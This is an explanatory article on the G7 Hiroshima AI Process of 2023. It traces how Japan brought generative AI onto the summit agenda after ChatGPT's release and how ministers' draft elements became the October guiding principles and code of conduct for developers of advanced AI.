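# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and its 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI

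## The G7 and the rules for AI in early 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is a series of talks on generative and other advanced artificial intelligence that the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) began in May 2023, at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan. Its main products, issued on 30 October 2023, are eleven Guiding Principles for organizations developing advanced AI systems and an International Code of Conduct that sets out actions for applying the principles. Both are voluntary. In the accompanying statement, the G7 (2023) called on developers to commit to applying the code and promised to review both texts as the technology changed.

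### How the G7 works

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. It began in 1975, when the leaders of six of these countries met outside Paris to discuss currencies, trade and the oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and the forerunner of the EU in 1977. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7*, the group works by consensus and has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Any member can therefore block a text, and the group has no permanent staff to draft one.

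Much depends on the presidency, which rotates among the member countries in a fixed order and runs from January to December. The EU has no turn. The country holding the presidency sets the year's priorities, hosts the summit and organizes the ministers' meetings. Japan held it in 2023, for the seventh time according to *The G7* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The yearly handover leaves little time for ambitious projects. A project that leaders start at a May summit has a little over seven months before another government, with its own priorities, takes over.

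Officials and ministers do most of the G7's work. Officials in working groups prepare the ministers' meetings, where ministers for a given field, such as digital affairs or health, agree on positions. The leaders' personal negotiators, called "sherpas", and their deputies handle the summit text. *What is the G7 and how does it operate?*, from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), credits them with the groundwork for what summits produce. Leaders then talk face to face and issue the agreed text, the communiqué. They can also refer a subject back to their ministers and issue a separate statement on it later in the year, which is how the AI texts came about.

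A communiqué binds the governments behind it politically but not legally, because that is what they intend. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), an undertaking is an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding. This excludes documents intended to carry political or moral weight, such as the regulation's example, the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration on security and cooperation in Europe. Vague wording is further evidence that the parties did not intend to be legally bound. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too unspecific to make a legal agreement, and G7 communiqués contain many sentences of that kind.

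The G7 still has a fair amount of political weight. Its member countries hold about a tenth of the world's population and produce about 45% of its output, by BMZ's figures. The German Federal Ministry of Health, in *The Group of Seven*, notes that many other countries and international organizations look to the group's decisions. Members also keep a good share of their summit commitments, which the G7 Research Group, in *Background on Compliance Assessments*, defines as specific, public, collectively agreed promises of future action. Average compliance across all subjects is 78%, according to *G7 France*, a volume on the group's Évian summit. But governments tend to promise what they already plan to do, and the score covers only their own conduct, so it is weak evidence of how companies will treat a text addressed to them.

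### Generative AI becomes a matter for governments

Generative AI is machine learning that produces new content, such as text, images, sound, video or computer code, usually in answer to a prompt. In *Generative AI Issues*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization for economic cooperation, dates generative AI's arrival to 2018, with the first "deepfake" videos and the early language models that followed them. Much of the AI that had occupied regulators until then did narrower tasks, such as flagging suspicious payments, ranking job applicants or matching faces to photographs.

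Most generative products are built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. For example, the San Francisco company OpenAI adapted its chatbot ChatGPT from a general language model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored answers, then adjusted the chatbot to give answers that scored well.

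Many firms can build products on one foundation model. By March 2023, Microsoft's search engine Bing already ran on the technology behind ChatGPT under licence, as D'Emilio and O'Brien reported in *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023). This makes regulation difficult because a fault in the model can appear in every product built on it, and the firms selling those products may be unable to find or fix it. Rules that govern each use of AI separately will reach those firms but may miss the model's developer.

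OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, warning that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December, a figure that appears in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), and 100 million monthly users in January. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, as Hu noted in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The January estimate drew on web-traffic data rather than OpenAI's own counts. Teachers were already worried about cheating, and others about misinformation.

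On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had taken ChatGPT offline to fix a bug that had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The company later found that the bug might also have exposed personal data of 1.2% of paying subscribers. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets out the authority's findings under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for using it in training. The chatbot gave out inaccurate information about individuals, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. OpenAI had 20 days to report on remedies or face a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its annual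 worldwide revenue. It blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate.

The Italian order showed that a regulator could use existing law to take a chatbot off a national market within days. But the authority's powers covered only personal data, and it could act because ChatGPT handled such data. Privacy law would have given it little basis to act if the concern had been that a model could help someone write malicious software.

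In the same week, a group of scientists and technology executives published a letter asking companies to pause developing more powerful models until the autumn. The president of the Italian authority, Pasquale Stanzione, said on television that he had signed it. BEUC, a European consumer group, asked for investigations across the EU, arguing that the Union's planned AI law might be years from taking effect. On 4 May, about five months after ChatGPT's release, Britain's competition regulator announced that it would examine how AI might affect consumers, businesses and the economy, according to Insurance Journal's *World's Governments Race to Regulate AI Tools* (2023).

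### The OECD principles and the Global Partnership

Governments did not start from nothing. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's members had adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Six other countries signed up with them, for a total of 42. The text rests on five value-based principles:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet and help to reduce inequalities.
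- Human-centred values and fairness: those who build or run AI should respect human rights, the rule of law and democratic values, and keep safeguards such as room for a human to decide.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom its output harms should be able to challenge it.
- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and those responsible should manage its risks throughout its life.
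- Accountability: those who build or run AI should answer for its proper functioning, each according to their role.

Five recommendations to governments follow, on research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international cooperation. None of this has legal force. When it announced the principles, the OECD (2019) argued that this need not matter much, and pointed to its older privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The argument is reasonable, but this kind of influence depends on later legislation, which takes time.

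Japan helped spread the OECD's AI principles. In June 2019 it chaired a meeting in Tsukuba of trade and digital ministers from the G20, a wider group that includes China, India and Russia, none of them OECD members. The ministers committed to a human-centred approach to AI, under principles drawn from the OECD's and with the same five headings (G20, 2019). They stated that these principles were non-binding. Four years before Hiroshima, Japan had already brought governments with very different politics to agree on a text about AI, though in very general terms.

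The second international initiative was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which Canada and France proposed in 2018. Fourteen countries, including every G7 member, and the EU founded it on 15 June 2020. Its founding statement (Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, 2020) commits it to the values in the OECD text and gives it a secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Montréal and Paris. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society carry out research and practical projects in four groups, which cover responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. The founders gave GPAI no part in setting or enforcing rules for companies.

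Neither arrangement contained specific duties for the makers of the most capable models. The OECD principles apply to "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who only operate one. The same provisions cover a hospital that buys scheduling software and a laboratory that trains a foundation model, each "according to their respective roles". The 2019 text has no clause on adversarial testing before release or on the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who holds them can use to run it. Its definition of an AI system referred to predictions, recommendations and decisions, a poor description of what a system that writes essays produces. The OECD added "content" to the definition in November 2023 to make clear that the principles covered generative AI.

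The breadth was arguably deliberate. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to outlast any one generation of technology, and it called the 2023 change a clarification. On that reading, OpenAI was already responsible for managing the risks of its system at every stage from the day it released ChatGPT. But nobody could say what would meet that responsibility. A developer could apply "a systematic risk management approach" by spending months attacking its own model or by filling in a spreadsheet. Nobody would have been checking, either. The OECD's digital policy committee had to report within five years, by 2024, on how the recommendation was working, but companies did not have to report anything.

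### Where the members stood at home

National law was also unsettled, and the table shows where it stood in the spring of 2023. France, Germany and Italy share the EU's row because the draft AI Act would apply directly in all three.

| G7 member | General AI law | What applied in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (with France, Germany and Italy) | Draft AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021; Parliament still working out its position | Existing EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation |
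| United States | No general federal statute | Existing federal and state law; a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (January 2023) |
| Japan | No general statute | Non-binding government guidelines and existing law |
| United Kingdom | No general statute; a March 2023 plan to rely on existing regulators | Existing law on data protection, competition, safety and equality |
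| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, before Parliament since June 2022 | Existing law, including federal privacy law |

No member had a general AI statute in force, and of the two bills only the European one would become law. The Commission had drafted its bill before ChatGPT existed and had based it on how AI was used, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses, so Parliament was now deciding what to add for foundation models. The British government planned instead to divide responsibility among its regulators for human rights, health and safety, and competition rather than create a new body, Insurance Journal reported. Because the G7 worked by consensus, a common text on generative AI would have to suit both the EU, which was writing a detailed statute, and the British, Japanese and American governments, which had no such bill before their legislatures.

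## How Japan brought generative AI to the Hiroshima summit

Japan took over the G7 presidency about a month after ChatGPT's release. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed six items for the digital ministers' meeting in April 2023, with cross-border data flows first and "Responsible AI and Global AI Governance" fifth. Generative AI had no item of its own, but by 20 May the leaders had instructed their ministers to set up talks on it.

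### Japan's earlier work on AI and data

Japan had already proposed draft AI guidelines in the G7 during its previous presidency, in 2016. G7 ministers later credited the discussion that followed with helping to prepare the OECD's 2019 AI principles. Japan also chaired GPAI in 2022–2023.

Japan's larger digital project was "Data Free Flow with Trust", which Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, proposed at Davos in 2019. The idea was that data should move freely between countries as long as people can trust that their privacy, security and intellectual property will stay protected abroad. G20 and G7 meetings endorsed it in 2019, 2021 and 2022. But Hiroki Habuka noted in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that these endorsements had not produced a specific framework for cooperation. In 2023, Japan wanted a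 permanent arrangement.

The data project is relevant to AI because G7 members' data laws also differ, and the group had already found a way to work around that. Governments looked for common elements in their existing laws rather than trying to write a single law, hoping for what they called "future interoperability". Japan later used the term "interoperability" again when the AI talks ran into difficulty.

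### Kishida, OpenAI and the summit agenda

Japan's digital minister, Taro Kono, made the first public push. On 7 April he said he wanted the G7's digital ministers to discuss ChatGPT and similar systems and issue a "united message of G7", according to Arab News' *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023).

Three days later, on 10 April, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Tokyo. The chief cabinet secretary told reporters that they discussed the technology's progress and merits, as well as risks such as privacy and copyright infringement. Altman said they had talked about the upsides "and how to mitigate the downsides", according to LatestLY's *ChatGPT developer willing to open office in Japan amid concern over use*. He also said that OpenAI was considering opening an office in Japan. In a separate meeting at the ruling party's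 headquarters, he said he hoped Japan would help make rules for AI.

Altman and Kishida both had something to gain from the meeting. Eleven days after Italy's order against ChatGPT, Altman was meeting the leader of a G7 government that was willing to consider using the chatbot in its own offices once it had resolved concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. Kishida could present himself as ahead of his peers. Seiji Kihara, his deputy chief cabinet secretary, sat in on the meeting and told constituents in his newsletter, *せいじ便り*, that Kishida had taken the lead among G7 leaders in meeting Altman (Kihara, 2023).

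Kono had already called for a G7 message before this meeting, and neither the government's spokesman nor the guest reported any discussion of a G7 initiative, which is reason to doubt that the Hiroshima AI Process began there. Kishida himself became more involved afterwards. On 19 April he told executives of regional newspapers that the leaders themselves would discuss ChatGPT, until then a subject for digital ministers, at Hiroshima. BusinessWorld's *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023) quotes him as saying, "International rules need to be created."

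Officials were working out Japan's domestic position at the same time. On 24 April a new team from across the ministries met for 25 minutes. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's minutes, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), the agenda covered precautions for using generative AI in government, examples of such use, and preparations for the G7. The digital ministers were due to meet five days later.

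### The ministers at Takasaki

Three Japanese ministers chaired the meeting, which took place on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, a city north-west of Tokyo. ChatGPT dominated the talks, and every minister spoke about AI, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report republished by Asia News Network (2023). But only ten of the 59 paragraphs in the ministers' declaration (G7, 2023) concern AI, and only one of those is about generative AI.

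In that paragraph the ministers recognized a need to take stock of the technology "in the near term" and planned further G7 discussions. They suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They also wanted to draw on the OECD for policy analysis and on GPAI for practical projects. The paragraph already contained nearly everything the leaders would say three weeks later about the content of the talks.

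The rest of the AI section deals with how seven countries and the EU could work together under different rules. The ministers wanted AI regulation to be "risk-based", meaning roughly that larger risks should get stricter measures, but they agreed less closely than the shared term suggested. Habuka pointed out that the EU's draft AI Act sorted systems into four risk classes by their purpose and users, while the American risk management framework has an organization assess each system by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A hiring tool could automatically fall into the EU's high-risk class but be rated low-risk in an American-style assessment.

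Mid-April drafts obtained by the Yomiuri went further by having the G7 aim for consistent AI rules. Negotiators also considered a phrase on evaluating AI models under common standards, but the final text included neither. The newspaper's sources attributed the loss of consistent rules to strong European resistance. The Europeans are thought to have feared that Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, would use a common position to hold back the EU's own law. At the meeting, the EU tried to have talks on AI rules described as a "long-term goal". Japan then got the ministers to accept the word "interoperability".

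This account relies on unnamed sources and one newspaper, but the final text is consistent with it. The ministers stressed interoperability between "AI governance frameworks" but accepted that members' approaches might vary. The only trace of the common evaluation standards is a remark that tools such as technical standards "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems".

Interoperability is a less demanding aim than common rules. Before the meeting, Habuka had described it in CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact* as a mechanism for letting a certificate or assessment required in one country be used in another. For example, a company that had assessed its system's effects on privacy under Canadian law might submit the same assessment in France, though the two laws could still differ in what they allowed. Habuka thought it was too early to discuss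 the details because most of the laws in question did not yet exist.

The ministers attached an action plan on the subject, which fills about a page. In it the G7 promised to:

- raise awareness of international technical standards for AI, help people take part in writing them, and encourage their adoption;
- hold a workshop or roundtable on governance frameworks and on tools such as risk assessments, audits and possible certification schemes;
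- work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy;
- encourage developing and emerging economies to apply the OECD principles.

The plan contains no dates, budget or named officials, and no member committed to accepting another's certificates. Its title was also ambiguous. In English the plan promotes interoperability between "tools for trustworthy AI", but Japan's Cabinet Office presented it as a plan for interoperability between "AI governance frameworks". The Cabinet Office's wording is considerably broader, since a framework can be an entire body of law, and the plan contains little that would connect one body of law to another.

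The ministers made more progress on data flows, endorsing a new body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, to put Data Free Flow with Trust into practice. The Japan Times (2023) described smoother data flows as one of Japan's key goals for the meeting, but led its report with the call for faster talks on AI.

### Why Japan wanted to lead

Kishida kept the subject in the news during the three weeks before the summit. On 9 May he met six people in their thirties and forties who worked in AI. One of them, Takahiro Anno, demonstrated a program that could imitate Kishida's voice after two hours of training, according to Sim's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (2023). Another called for international rules, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). At the meeting, Kishida announced an AI Strategy Council of outside experts and ministers, which met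 two days later. On 15 May, four days before the leaders' agreement, he said that he wanted to drive a "Hiroshima AI Process".

In public, officials justified this by the nature of the technology. Kishida told the council on 11 May that AI crosses borders and that every government was looking for its own balance between promotion and regulation, so Japan, as G7 chair, had to lead on common understanding and rules. Kihara gave much the same reason in his newsletter, and added that Japan had to respond quickly to a worldwide race to develop and use AI. A year later, Kishida (2024), in *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, spoke of reducing risks such as disinformation while making the most of AI's opportunities. These are good reasons for some country to convene talks, but they do not explain why Japan was so eager to do it.

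Japan ended up acting as a bridge between the EU and the United States, and it brokered the compromise at Takasaki, but a wish to play that role is a weaker explanation of what it set out to do. Habuka's survey of the members before the summit grouped Japan with the United Kingdom and, for the time being, the United States, against those that favoured comprehensive binding law. He thought Japan was well placed to move the G7 forward because it had a clear and consistent approach of its own, a reason that does not depend on neutrality. If the Yomiuri's account is right, the Europeans did not regard Japan as neutral either.

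The evidence for an industrial motive is stronger, and much of it comes from the government. Kishida said on 25 April that Japan supported developing industrial uses of generative AI, according to The Daily Star's *Japan supports industrial use of AI* (2023). The same month, a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a plan, *The AI White Paper* (2023), with chapters on building up Japan's capacity to develop AI and on a new approach to regulating it. By Sim's count, at least six cabinet ministers had publicly promoted ChatGPT by mid-May.

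The minutes of the 11 May council meeting, Japan's Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), show the economic concerns behind the enthusiasm. One member warned that Japan already ran a digital trade deficit of 4.7 trillion yen and that cloud services alone might produce a deficit of nearly 10 trillion yen by 2030. This member argued that Japan was growing poorer as it digitized. The economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, promised more computing power for companies that wanted to build large language models. Another member wanted the government to handle the risks through international cooperation and, as far as possible, non-binding measures.

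None of the speakers said that Japan should use the G7 to protect its AI industry, so that motive is an inference. A remark by a government source to the Asahi Shimbun, quoted by Sim, complicates that inference. The source said Japan was the tortoise in AI and was overtaking the hares while regulations made them rest. On that view, Japan gained from strict rules elsewhere and had no need to argue against them. But strict common rules would have held Japan back too. A process that aimed at interoperability and left national law alone avoided that risk, and it might make Japanese products easier to sell in Europe.

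Japan probably chose the timing and the name for prestige. Unsurprisingly, no official gave this as a motive, but one council member complained that Japan had little presence at international meetings of AI specialists and that others would not see it as a player unless it attended. Hiroshima was both the summit's location and Kishida's own constituency. In Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting*, the Yomiuri later wrote of his "strong desire" for the initiative. Japan holds the G7 presidency only about once every seven years, and it had little to lose by putting its name on the first G7 talks about the year's most talked-about technology.

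### Paragraph 38 of the communiqué

The leaders discussed AI on 19 May, over a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. Kishida told the others that trustworthy AI required progress on Data Free Flow with Trust, an older project of his, and offered a Japanese contribution to the new body, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). The G7 published the agreed text the next day as *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023). Its opening summary lists AI last among sixteen aims, after Ukraine, nuclear disarmament, food, health and migration. Paragraph 38, under the heading "Digital", contains the detail.

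The leaders began the paragraph by admitting that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". This cautious statement covers virtual worlds and quantum computing as well as AI. They then called for governance to be updated in line with democratic values, including fairness, accountability, transparency, safety and privacy.

They also stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks, while recognizing that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". This allowed the EU to finish its AI Act and Japan to keep its guidelines without departing from what they had agreed. It also made a single legal standard unlikely, because members had accepted from the start that their policy instruments could differ. Habuka likewise read the G7 texts as not intended to harmonize members' approaches.

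The leaders then turned to generative AI and told "relevant ministers" to set up the Hiroshima AI process. A working group of G7 members would run the talks, which were to be inclusive and involve the OECD and GPAI. Much of the language came from Takasaki, so the changes are easy to find.

| Subject | Ministers at Takasaki, 30 April | Leaders at Hiroshima, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Taking stock of generative AI | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
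| Next step | A plan to convene future discussions | An order to ministers to set up a working group |
| Deadline | None | "by the end of this year" |
| False information | Disinformation, including foreign manipulation | Foreign manipulation, including disinformation |
| Who leads on technical standards | "private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | "multi-stakeholder processes" |
| Existing law | No equivalent phrase on standards | Standards work to be "respectful of legally binding frameworks" |

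The last two changes suited the EU, which was about to have a binding framework and had reason to worry about standards written mainly by companies. A smaller change concerned false information. The ministers at Takasaki had treated foreign manipulation as an example of disinformation, while the leaders made foreign manipulation the topic and disinformation an example of it. The new wording focused on campaigns by hostile states and gave less weight to domestic cases, such as a political party's faked video.

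Otherwise the topics stayed the same: governance, intellectual property, transparency, information manipulation and responsible use. These were only suggestions of what the discussions "could include". Citizens of the member countries were already disputing some of them. RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* mentioned legal battles over creators' claims that developers had scraped their work without permission, while Japan's copyright law, by Habuka's account, already let developers copy data for training. The list left out catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, which the October texts would include.

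The working group was new, but several press reports emphasized technical standards instead. RTÉ's report and Tempo's *G7 Calls for Adoption of International Technical Standards for AI* both featured the standards in their headlines, although the ministers had already encouraged adopting such standards in April.

### What the leaders added to the ministers' plan

At Takasaki the ministers encouraged the leaders to "take note" of their discussions but did not ask them for instructions. On 11 May the communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, wrote to the AI Strategy Council that the G7 had already agreed to create a forum on generative AI and that Japan would set it up quickly and lead it. Some kind of talks would probably have gone ahead even without paragraph 38.

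The most useful addition was a deadline, although the governments did not make entirely clear what had to happen by then. In the English text, the leaders asked for a process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could mean that the talks had to start or finish by then. In the official Japanese translation, ministers were to establish the process within the year. A first meeting in December would have met that requirement, and The Japan Times reported only that the initiative would start later in 2023. But according to Japan's summary of the 19 May lunch, ministers were to discuss the matter promptly and report the results within the year. Bloomberg's report, which the Dnipropetrovsk Investment Agency reposted as *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up 'Hiroshima Process' to Govern AI*, described the agreement in the same terms. Japan had good reason to prefer the stricter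 version, since its presidency ended on 31 December.

Besides the digital ministers, the "relevant ministers" in the order could include those responsible for copyright or foreign policy, whose subjects were on the list. The leaders had commissioned the work, so the results could go back to them for approval, which would give any eventual text more weight with companies than a declaration from a ministers' meeting. A government that had agreed to the process at Hiroshima would also find it more awkward to block the outcome in the autumn, although the consensus rule still allowed it to.

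The ministers had about seven months, but the leaders had not specified what that outcome should be. The leaders ordered discussions, and paragraph 38 does not request principles, a code of conduct or any other document. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, called the leaders' conversation "a good start". He said the leaders had asked their teams to work out "the right format" for an international discussion of norms and standards, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards*.

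## From the May mandate to the October texts

By early September the ministers had decided to write rules for developers. The leaders welcomed two finished texts on 30 October, two months before the year-end deadline.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Leaders order talks on generative AI |
| 30–31 May | Japan sets up the working group, which meets for the first time; the EU and the United States announce a voluntary AI code |
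| June | Japan sends G7 members a questionnaire on generative AI |
| 5 July | The working group meets again |
| July–August | The OECD analyses the answers |
| 7 September | Ministers issue ten draft elements for developers; the OECD publishes its report |
| Early October | Japan consults companies and other governments in Kyoto |
| 13 October | The European Commission opens a survey on eleven draft principles |
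| 30 October | Leaders welcome the Guiding Principles and the code |
| 1 December | Ministers agree a wider policy framework and a work plan for 2024 |

### The working group

Japan's communications ministry set up the group with the country's Digital Agency and economy ministry. Its members were the national representatives who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting, according to 上河辺 (2023), in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*. So the delegations that had argued over "consistent" rules in April now had to draft something together. 上河辺 says they first met on 31 May, though Komiya (2023), in *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*, had given the date as 30 May.

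The chair was Yoichi Iida, a senior official at the communications ministry. His June 2024 slides, *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024), list him as holding this post and chairing the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, but do not show when he took up either role. If he held both in 2023, he was running the G7 talks while chairing the committee responsible for the OECD principles on which the G7 wanted to build.

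The OECD and GPAI took part alongside the governments. Outside experts contributed less directly, through an online roundtable that the OECD held on 31 May at the G7's request. Its co-chairs were Francesca Rossi of IBM, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Schönstein of Germany's labour ministry. According to *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), the discussion covered how governments might write rules for the "controlled release" of high-impact models, how to allow regulatory experiments, and how to measure AI's abilities against those of humans. The question about release is the closest to the G7's later request that developers test their systems before putting them on the market.

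### The transatlantic code

Also on 31 May, the EU and the United States announced plans for a code of their own. They were meeting in Luleå, Sweden, as the Trade and Technology Council, their forum for coordinating policy. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, said she expected a draft within weeks. Officials would then ask industry for comments and invite companies to sign. She presented the code as a stopgap because the EU's AI Act might not take effect for up to three years, according to Courthouse News.

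Vestager hoped to bring in Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, as The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported. All but India were G7 members already discussing the same subject in the working group. According to the law firm Covington's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*, the EU and the United States would present the finished code to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, with non-binding standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency.

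The two sides were more cautious in writing. The AI section of the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) does not mention a code. There they agreed to give generative AI more attention in an existing joint plan on measuring and managing AI risks, and said this work would "complement the G7 Hiroshima AI process".

The transatlantic draft probably fed into the G7 text. Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describe the G7 principles and code as "based on EU and US drafts". Vestager also held bilateral talks with the Japanese chair. 上河辺 refers to a ministry briefing that covered both those talks and the July working group meeting. In a statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, the Council later urged American and European developers to apply the Hiroshima code, so a separate transatlantic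 code would have had little purpose.

But Malgieri and Kamath make their remark in passing and do not match any clause to a draft. American ideas could also have come from the voluntary commitments that the White House announced with leading AI companies in July. Several of the elements that ministers published in September resemble those commitments.

### The OECD's questionnaire

In June, Japan sent the other members a questionnaire about their main concerns and hopes for generative AI, based on the priorities in the Hiroshima communiqué. Members also suggested joint projects, such as research on how to tell AI-generated disinformation from genuine material. At Japan's request, the OECD analysed the answers, and on 7 September it published the results with a short history of the technology in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

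Every respondent named disinformation, and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it, as a risk. According to 上河辺, most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. Canada's privacy commissioner listed the risks to Parliament in the same order that autumn, followed by exaggerated bias and discrimination, according to openparliament.ca. In their summary of the report, the ministers also listed transparency, fairness, and security and safety. The opportunities they named were higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

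The OECD called the results a "snapshot in time", indicative of trends in the first half of 2023. At most eight governments answered, counting the EU, so "most" may mean only five. The counts measure how widely governments shared a concern, not how likely or serious the harm is. Governments were also asked about the leaders' priorities, so they were likely to repeat some of them.

The ranking also had a limited effect on the eleven principles that followed. All the respondents had named disinformation, but none of the principles has it in its heading, and it is covered mainly by the principle on marking AI-generated content. Intellectual property got its own principle, but only after September.

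### Ten elements for developers

The ministers met by video for an hour on 7 September, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Eight delegations, the OECD and GPAI were on the call, which left little time for drafting, so officials had presumably settled the text beforehand.

The G7 ministers' main decision in their September statement was to deal with developers first. They accepted that everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI shares responsibility for its risks, but called a code for developers of advanced systems "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" because the technology was improving so fast (G7, 2023). They promised to present principles and a code for these developers to the G7 leaders, and to add principles for everyone else by the end of the year.

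This was narrower than Japan had planned over the summer. In *Japan's plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process*, Access Partnership expected the September report to include a draft code that distinguished between developing, providing and using AI. Leaving out providers and users made the task easier, because few organizations were building the most capable models, but it meant that a bank or hospital adapting such a model had to wait for guidance.

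The ministers drafted a list of ten elements that principles for developers "could include", but nobody had yet committed to any of them. The table compares this list with the headings in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, the final text of 30 October.

| | Draft elements, 7 September | Final principles, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
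| 1 | Take safety measures and consider societal risks before deployment | Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development and deployment |
| 2 | "Endeavor to" identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment | Identify and mitigate vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse |
| 3 | Publicly report what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | The same for advanced AI systems, with accountability as a further aim |
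| 4 | Work toward sharing information responsibly | Work towards sharing information responsibly and reporting incidents |
| 5 | Develop and disclose risk management plans and related policies | Develop, implement and disclose governance and risk management policies |
| 6 | Invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | Invest in and implement these controls, along with physical security |
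| 7 | Develop and deploy watermarking or other ways to identify AI-generated content | The same, "where technically feasible" |
| 8 | Prioritize research on societal, environmental and safety risks | Prioritize research on societal, safety and security risks |
| 9 | Prioritize AI that addresses problems such as climate, health or education | Essentially unchanged |
| 10 | Advance the development of, and alignment with, recognized technical standards | Advance the development and, "where appropriate", adoption of technical standards |
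| 11 | No equivalent | Implement appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property |

Several revisions made the text firmer. Earlier wording asked developers only to "endeavor" to find vulnerabilities, so they could point to their efforts whatever the result. The final version drops that word and asks them to find and fix vulnerabilities. It also adds "implement" to the fifth and sixth principles, under which a company could previously have disclosed a risk management plan without carrying it out. In September, the first principle covered only the period before release, but the final version extends it to the whole life of the system.

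In the fourth principle, incident reporting is more concrete than information sharing. Almost anything a company chooses to share can count as "information", but an incident is an actual event, and outsiders may hear about it and ask why the company did not report it. The principle is still a weak reporting duty, because developers need only "work towards" it and the G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive the reports.

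The eighth heading replaces "environmental" with "security" and no longer explicitly calls for prioritizing research on environmental impacts. However, developers who sign up to the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* still commit to managing risks that include "environmental and climate impacts". A reader who sees only the principles would not learn that the code covers environmental harm.

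The tenth principle became more flexible. Ministers had first asked for "alignment with" internationally recognized standards, with no exceptions. The later wording calls for "adoption" of standards "where appropriate". "Adoption" is if anything a stronger word, since it means using a standard rather than just being consistent with it. But "where appropriate" lets a developer decide that a given standard does not suit its system, and the G7 did not explain what would make adoption inappropriate.

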